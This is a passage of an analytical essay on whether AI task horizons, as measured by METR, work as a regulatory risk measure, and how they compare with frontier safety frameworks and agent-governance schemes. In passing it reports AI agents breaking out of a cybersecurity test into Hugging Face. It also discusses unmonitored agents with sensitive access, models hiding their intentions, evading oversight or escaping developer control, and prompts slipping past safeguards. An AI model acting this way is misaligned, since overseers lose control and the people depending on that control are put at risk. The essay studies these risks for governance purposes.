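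The speed of progress is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model. This helps forecasters more than regulators, who have to make decisions about particular models.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work that researchers measured. Kwa gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on those tasks. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

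For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human may not predict AI success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate on freelance software jobs and their price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time only weakly predicts success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time is a poor predictor, a horizon means little, and a model could have a dangerous skill that no horizon would reflect.

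These tests also can't show which tasks a model gets right 99% of the time. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but it extrapolates this from a curve fitted mostly to much longer tasks. To measure it properly, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on far fewer tasks would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

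This gap matters most for single irreversible actions. Someone who connects a model to a gas vent wants to know whether it fails once in 1,000 readings or once in a million, and a task horizon can't measure failure rates anywhere near that low.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks by testing models on a new set that includes much longer and more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

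Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying enough skilled people to spend a week on each would be very expensive. METR can now report longer horizons, but the human times behind them are less certain than for a one-hour task that several people had completed while being timed.

Models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at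 them.

The way companies train models probably explains part of this. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it might take years to find out whether the choice was good.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared horizons for real work, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google, with horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

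However, real work includes some jobs that nobody could have finished, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 15% of jobs are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a *β* of 1, that alone makes the 80% horizon four times shorter. This is much less than a factor of 33, so Naam is probably right that much of the gap is real.

This gap should not reassure us much about danger, though. An exploit either gives the attacker control of the computer or it doesn't, so hacking is more like METR's original tasks than like ordinary work at Google. A long campaign to take power would depend far more on judgment, because the AI would have to win over allies and nobody would be grading its work. The published horizons may be a fair guide to the danger from hacking but overstate how close models are to running such a campaign.

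### Equal steps that are not equally hard

METR's charts use a scale on which every doubling of the horizon takes up the same space, so it is natural to read equal steps as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they are. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

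$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - \beta f(\log t)$$

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *a* is its ability, *t* is the human time, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The only restriction on *f* was that it could never fall as tasks got longer. The versions fitted this way predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

The fitted *f* is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task in METR's set was only slightly harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

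The correction most affects AIs from the GPT-4 period, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and hardly affects the strongest ones. It matters now because nobody knows the shape of *f* for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the old set ends. If *f* is flat between one week and ten weeks, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from one week to ten and cause a false alarm. If *f* is steep there, models could become far more capable while their horizons barely changed, and a regulator waiting for the next doubling would get no warning.

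### What a one-hour horizon leaves open

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and someone wants to use it for a harmful task that would take an expert ten hours. The horizon alone doesn't determine the chance of success, because two models with the same horizon can have success rates that fall at different rates as tasks get longer.

One possibility is a constant failure rate. If the model has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work without a fatal mistake, its chance of getting through ten hours is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.1%. With METR's logistic curve and a *β* of 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the attacker can make 100 independent tries, the difference is enormous:

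| Task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, one try | 71% | 67% |
| One hour, one try | 50% | 50% |
| Two hours, one try | 25% | 33% |
| Ten hours, one try | 0.1% | 9% |
| Ten hours, 100 tries | 9% | Over 99.9% |

The curves nearly agree around the horizon, where most of the informative data are, but diverge farther from it, where the danger might be. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the same two curve shapes on a collection of mathematical programming problems. Both gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons, so a good fit around the 50% point helps little in choosing between them. The paper describes METR's logistic curve as a convenient form that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

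The last row also assumes that the tries are independent. GPT-5's results suggest they aren't, since it always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third and sometimes passed the rest. Suppose its success rate on the mixed third is 50%. Its average over all the tasks is then 50%, as the horizon implies. If it had an independent 50% chance on every try at every task, ten tries would solve 99.9% of the tasks. With the three-way split, ten tries solve the easy third and nearly all of the mixed third, or about 67% in total, and further tries add almost nothing.

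GPT-5 isn't unusual in this. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each AI's set of repeated runs on each task. If runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length, as in the simpler model, about 60% of these sets would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

For the ten-hour task, a 9% success rate could mean that the model has a 9% chance of succeeding at each such task, or that it always succeeds at 9% of them and always fails at the rest. In the second case, 100 tries are no better than one. The attacker's chance of success after 100 tries is therefore between 9% and nearly 100%, and knowing that the model has a one-hour horizon doesn't narrow that range.

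Repeated tries can matter even on tasks that a model has always failed in testing, because METR normally runs a model only six times on each task. If the true success rate is 2%, all six runs will fail 89% of the time, and the task will look impossible. An attacker who made 100 independent tries at it would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

AISI's tests of simulated attacks on computer networks have the same limitation. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. The other models' failures don't rule out that they could sometimes succeed, because a model with a 20% chance per attempt would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

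How much this helps an attacker depends on how much a failed attempt sets them back and whether they can recognise a success. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can test thousands of exploits on it at home and use only the one that works. But someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might need weeks to find out that a single attempt had failed, and might never find out why.

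## Combining horizon with other measures of risk

Hardly anyone proposes to judge AI risk by horizon alone. Osogami comes closest with his limit on consecutive actions, but he also wants developers to file a list of the actions an agent may take. Cohen and colleagues combine horizon with a judgement about capability. The largest AI companies and the European Union rely on horizon much less. They set separate standards for different dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon gets their attention however short its horizon is.

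### How companies and the EU divide up the dangers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals separately with misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend), automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has one threshold for automating AI research and another for novel biological and chemical weapons. The report also separates reversible from irreversible threats in its argument about misalignment.

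*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for two of the risks, though neither rose above "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose because a classifier, an automated filter against misuse, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The gap would not have affected a horizon measurement.

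The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training to create a known threat, whether the help took one answer or a month of work. Horizon appeared under long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. This was one of several research areas that did not yet have thresholds. Irreversibility also affected which dangers OpenAI tracked, because it set thresholds only for those whose harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

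The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separated misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Its misuse levels covered cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For misalignment, the company asked whether a model could understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. The framework did not express any of these levels in hours.

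The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable. The code lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can contribute to risk. The same part of the code also covers access to tools and physical systems, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and whether harm could cascade or be hard to reverse.

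The Act uses a much simpler test to decide which models need this scrutiny. As Osogami explains, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers whose models exceed that threshold then face a long list of other questions.

Horizon matters most in assessments of autonomy and AI research, which makes sense because research takes a long time. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, relying mainly on difficult, long-horizon tasks. METR did not try to assess whether the model was aligned. For a March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used the model's time horizon alongside outside research, Anthropic's documents and several unreleased tests.

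METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control, considering the agents' means, motive and opportunity. A task horizon is evidence about an agent's means, but it provides very little evidence about its motive or opportunity to escape that control.

### When low risk depends on limited ability

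Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

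The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

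Limited ability is a perfectly good reason to think a system is safe, at least for now. A model that can't carry out a sabotage plan won't succeed at one, even if it would like to. But this kind of safety disappears as models improve. Suppose an assessor breaks the risk into three parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it, if it tries})$$

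Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it tries, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. With these invented numbers, the risk is 1 in 20,000. If the next model is certainly able and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 20. To bring it back to 1 in 20,000, the developer might have to show that the model has only a 0.5% chance of trying and that the safeguards have only a 1% chance of failing. That is much harder than making the original case, and METR's reviewers already doubted the evidence on both points. A more capable model may also be better at hiding its intentions, which would raise both probabilities.

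A rising task horizon can be a useful warning that an old safety argument is about to stop working, even if it is no evidence that the model is more likely to misbehave. The warning is less useful once models do so well on the tests that nobody can find their limits. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of AI research had reached that point, which left the company less sure of its "low" rating for automated research.

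In May, METR (2026) agreed that that risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because outside evidence showed they could not do key parts of AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

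"Limited capabilities" also has to mean limited relative to a particular danger. A model can be too weak to sabotage its developer and still contain enough virology knowledge to be dangerous.

### Three invented systems

The differences between these measures are easier to see with specific systems. Suppose a regulator has time to examine only one of the following.

- *The biology model* answers questions from the public and can take no other action. It knows as much practical virology as an expert, and each answer would take that expert about half an hour. It handles 2,000 conversations at once.
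- *The coding agent* has a task horizon of two working days. One copy runs in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and staff inspect its code before they use it.
- *The battery controllers* are the 10,000 copies from the earlier example, which can each charge a one-megawatt battery on a power grid with 500 megawatts in reserve.

The coding agent has the longest task horizon, planning horizon and run length, and the controllers have the shortest. Here 1 marks the system that looks most dangerous on each measure:

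| Measure | Biology model | Coding agent | Battery controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dangerous knowledge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Number of copies | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Shared failure | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A regulator who judged risk by horizon would examine the coding agent, which ranks last on four of the other five measures. The agent has a fair amount of knowledge about breaking into computers, but it can't reach any important ones, and staff can restore its environment from a saved copy. The controllers have no knowledge that would help a terrorist, but they directly control equipment on a grid that millions of people depend on.

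The biology model ranks highest on irreversibility because nobody can recall a released pathogen or make a person forget an answer. A controller can reverse a charging command in minutes, although the resulting blackout might last much longer. The biology model is also somewhat prone to shared failure, because a phrasing that gets past one copy's safeguards will probably work on the others. It ranks below the controllers on that measure because its users would still have to do the physical work separately, while the controllers could all act on the same faulty price at once.

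Adding up the rankings would be unreliable because the totals depend on how the regulator divides up the measures. Without horizon, the biology model and the controllers tie at 8 points (a lower total is worse), and the coding agent has 14. But "number of copies" and "shared failure" overlap a lot. If the regulator counts them as one measure, the biology model has 6 points and the controllers have 7, so the biology model looks worse even though neither system has changed.

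Rankings also ignore how large the differences are. If the grid operator had 10,000 megawatts in reserve, it could cover every battery charging at once, so simultaneous charging would not cause a blackout. The controllers would still rank first for access, number of copies and shared failure. It is better to use the rankings to choose which accidents or attacks to investigate, and then estimate how likely each is and how bad it would be.

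The coding agent's low rank for access also depends on its environment staying sealed. Someone could connect the agent to the internet in an afternoon without retraining it, which would make it a very different system. The seal might also fail. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A sealed coding agent is useless unless its code eventually leaves the environment, so the seal also depends on the staff's inspection of that code.

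Horizon is worth keeping in the assessment because a system that can do two days of skilled work has a much better chance of finding a gap in its environment, or of hiding a flaw in its code, than a system that can only turn a charger on or off. Horizon therefore affects how much confidence the regulator should have in the access ranking. It matters less for the biology model, which anyone can already talk to.

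### Two schemes that treat horizon as one factor

An early scheme appears in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Alan Chan and colleagues. They named four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic:

- underspecification, meaning that it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, meaning that it affects the world without a person in between;
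- goal-directedness, meaning that its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular objective;
- long-term planning, meaning that it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Horizon is the fourth item on Chan and colleagues' list. The battery controllers score low on it and high on directness, so the list would capture some of the danger from a single action. It would largely miss the biology model, which has no direct impact and plans nothing beyond its answer. Chan and colleagues set out to describe harms from one property of AI systems, not to provide a complete test of danger, so this isn't really a fault in their work. But a regulator who used the list as a general measure of risk would largely miss the danger from systems like the biology model. Chan and colleagues also insisted that recognising agency in a system should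 not take responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a more detailed scheme that rates each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings, combined with how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity is how far it can break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of work it can do. They mention task horizon only as one possible proxy for goal complexity, citing the study by Kwa and colleagues.

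Their efficacy levels come from a matrix. Every system that can only observe gets 0, and the rest get the following:

| | Simulated environment | Through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A system with a few simple physical actions can have the same efficacy as one with complete control of a simulation. A measure based on horizon leaves out efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless car a 4 for efficacy, ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, and AlphaGo, which can affect only a game of Go, a 1.

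Applying their definitions to the invented systems gives roughly these profiles:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| One battery controller | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The biology model's profile is identical to the one Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot that knew far less about virology. An assessor could raise the biology model's efficacy to 3 or 4 because its advice might have enormous effects through other people. The matrix allows this, but the assessor would already need to know about the model's dangerous knowledge, so the scheme would record the danger without helping to find it.

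One of the controllers gets a 3 for efficacy, but an assessor who treated all 10,000 as a single system might reasonably choose 5, the level that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate with controllers of critical infrastructure. They recognise that putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users can sharply increase its efficacy, but their levels don't include the number of copies, so the score depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system.

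They also write that highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause systemic effects across several sectors. The batteries are a counterexample, because a long blackout would affect nearly every sector. For agents with simple goals, they suggest straightforward tests that compare outputs with instructions, but testing a single controller this way would miss a failure shared across controllers.

The matrix already partly accounts for reversibility. It gives physical environments more weight than simulated ones, in part because people can't reset a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that adding speed, scale and explicit reversibility thresholds could improve the matrix. They also want assessors to re-examine agents regularly in each deployment, because new tools or memory can change the profile of the same model. Assessors would then notice if someone had connected the coding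 agent to the internet.

Other schemes use different factors. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) uses autonomy, complexity of decision-making, adaptability and potential impact. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws its list of features from 21 earlier works and includes the ability to communicate and coordinate with other agents. The battery controllers lack that ability but can still black out a region together. The potential impact factor could cover nearly any danger, but only if the assessor has thought of that danger.

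### What the extra measures cost

Adding measures creates more false alarms as well as catching more dangers. In the earlier example, a horizon threshold flagged 19 of 190 safe models, or 10%. Suppose the regulator now uses six measures, each of which independently flags 10% of the safe models. If one flag is enough to trigger a close examination, the regulator has to examine about 89 safe models instead of 19:

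$$190 \times (1 - 0.9^6) \approx 89$$

Requiring at least two flags would lower the figure from 89 to about 22. But a model that is dangerous for only one reason, such as its knowledge of virology, could then pass without anyone looking at it closely. In practice the measures would often flag the same models, because a capable model tends to do well on many tests, so 89 is probably too high.

Using several measures also makes models harder to compare. With horizon alone, any two measured models can be ranked, subject to the error bars. With six measures, one model can be worse on biology and better on access, and somebody has to decide which matters more. A company would have an interest in choosing a weighting that made its own model look safe.

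The dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, is partly about how much discretion a company should keep. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the policy's third version for dropping a commitment. Anthropic had promised to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk, even if others did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a rigid threshold can be wrong in ways nobody foresaw. But outsiders may never know whether a company has used its discretion well, while they can easily tell when it has broken a rigid rule.

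Outside reviewers don't entirely solve this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private information and let it share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

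The case for a simple rule is fairly strong. Osogami wants a measure that requires little knowledge of an agent or its surroundings. Developers define an agent's possible actions when they build it, and the agent can record the ones it takes, so a regulator can count them. He also thinks the computing power a model uses to reason after training would be hard to regulate, partly because it is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins.

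A simple number isn't necessarily a good threshold, though. Osogami himself calls the computing thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations arbitrary, and a limit of 100 consecutive actions could be just as arbitrary.

Regulators could keep much of the simplicity of a single measure by using several separate triggers for closer review, much as the EU uses training compute. The triggers could include a long horizon, a high score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and, whatever the system's horizon, control of equipment that people need to stay alive. Because each trigger would only lead to a review and would not determine whether a system was safe, regulators could set them without agreeing on how to weigh biological risks against risks to the electricity supply.

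Some of the extra information is also easy to get. A grid operator should already know how many controllers it has and how much power they draw, and a company can list the tools it has given an agent. Testing a model's answers to virology questions is far easier than running a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Shared failure is probably the hardest to measure accurately, because the input that triggers it may be rare.
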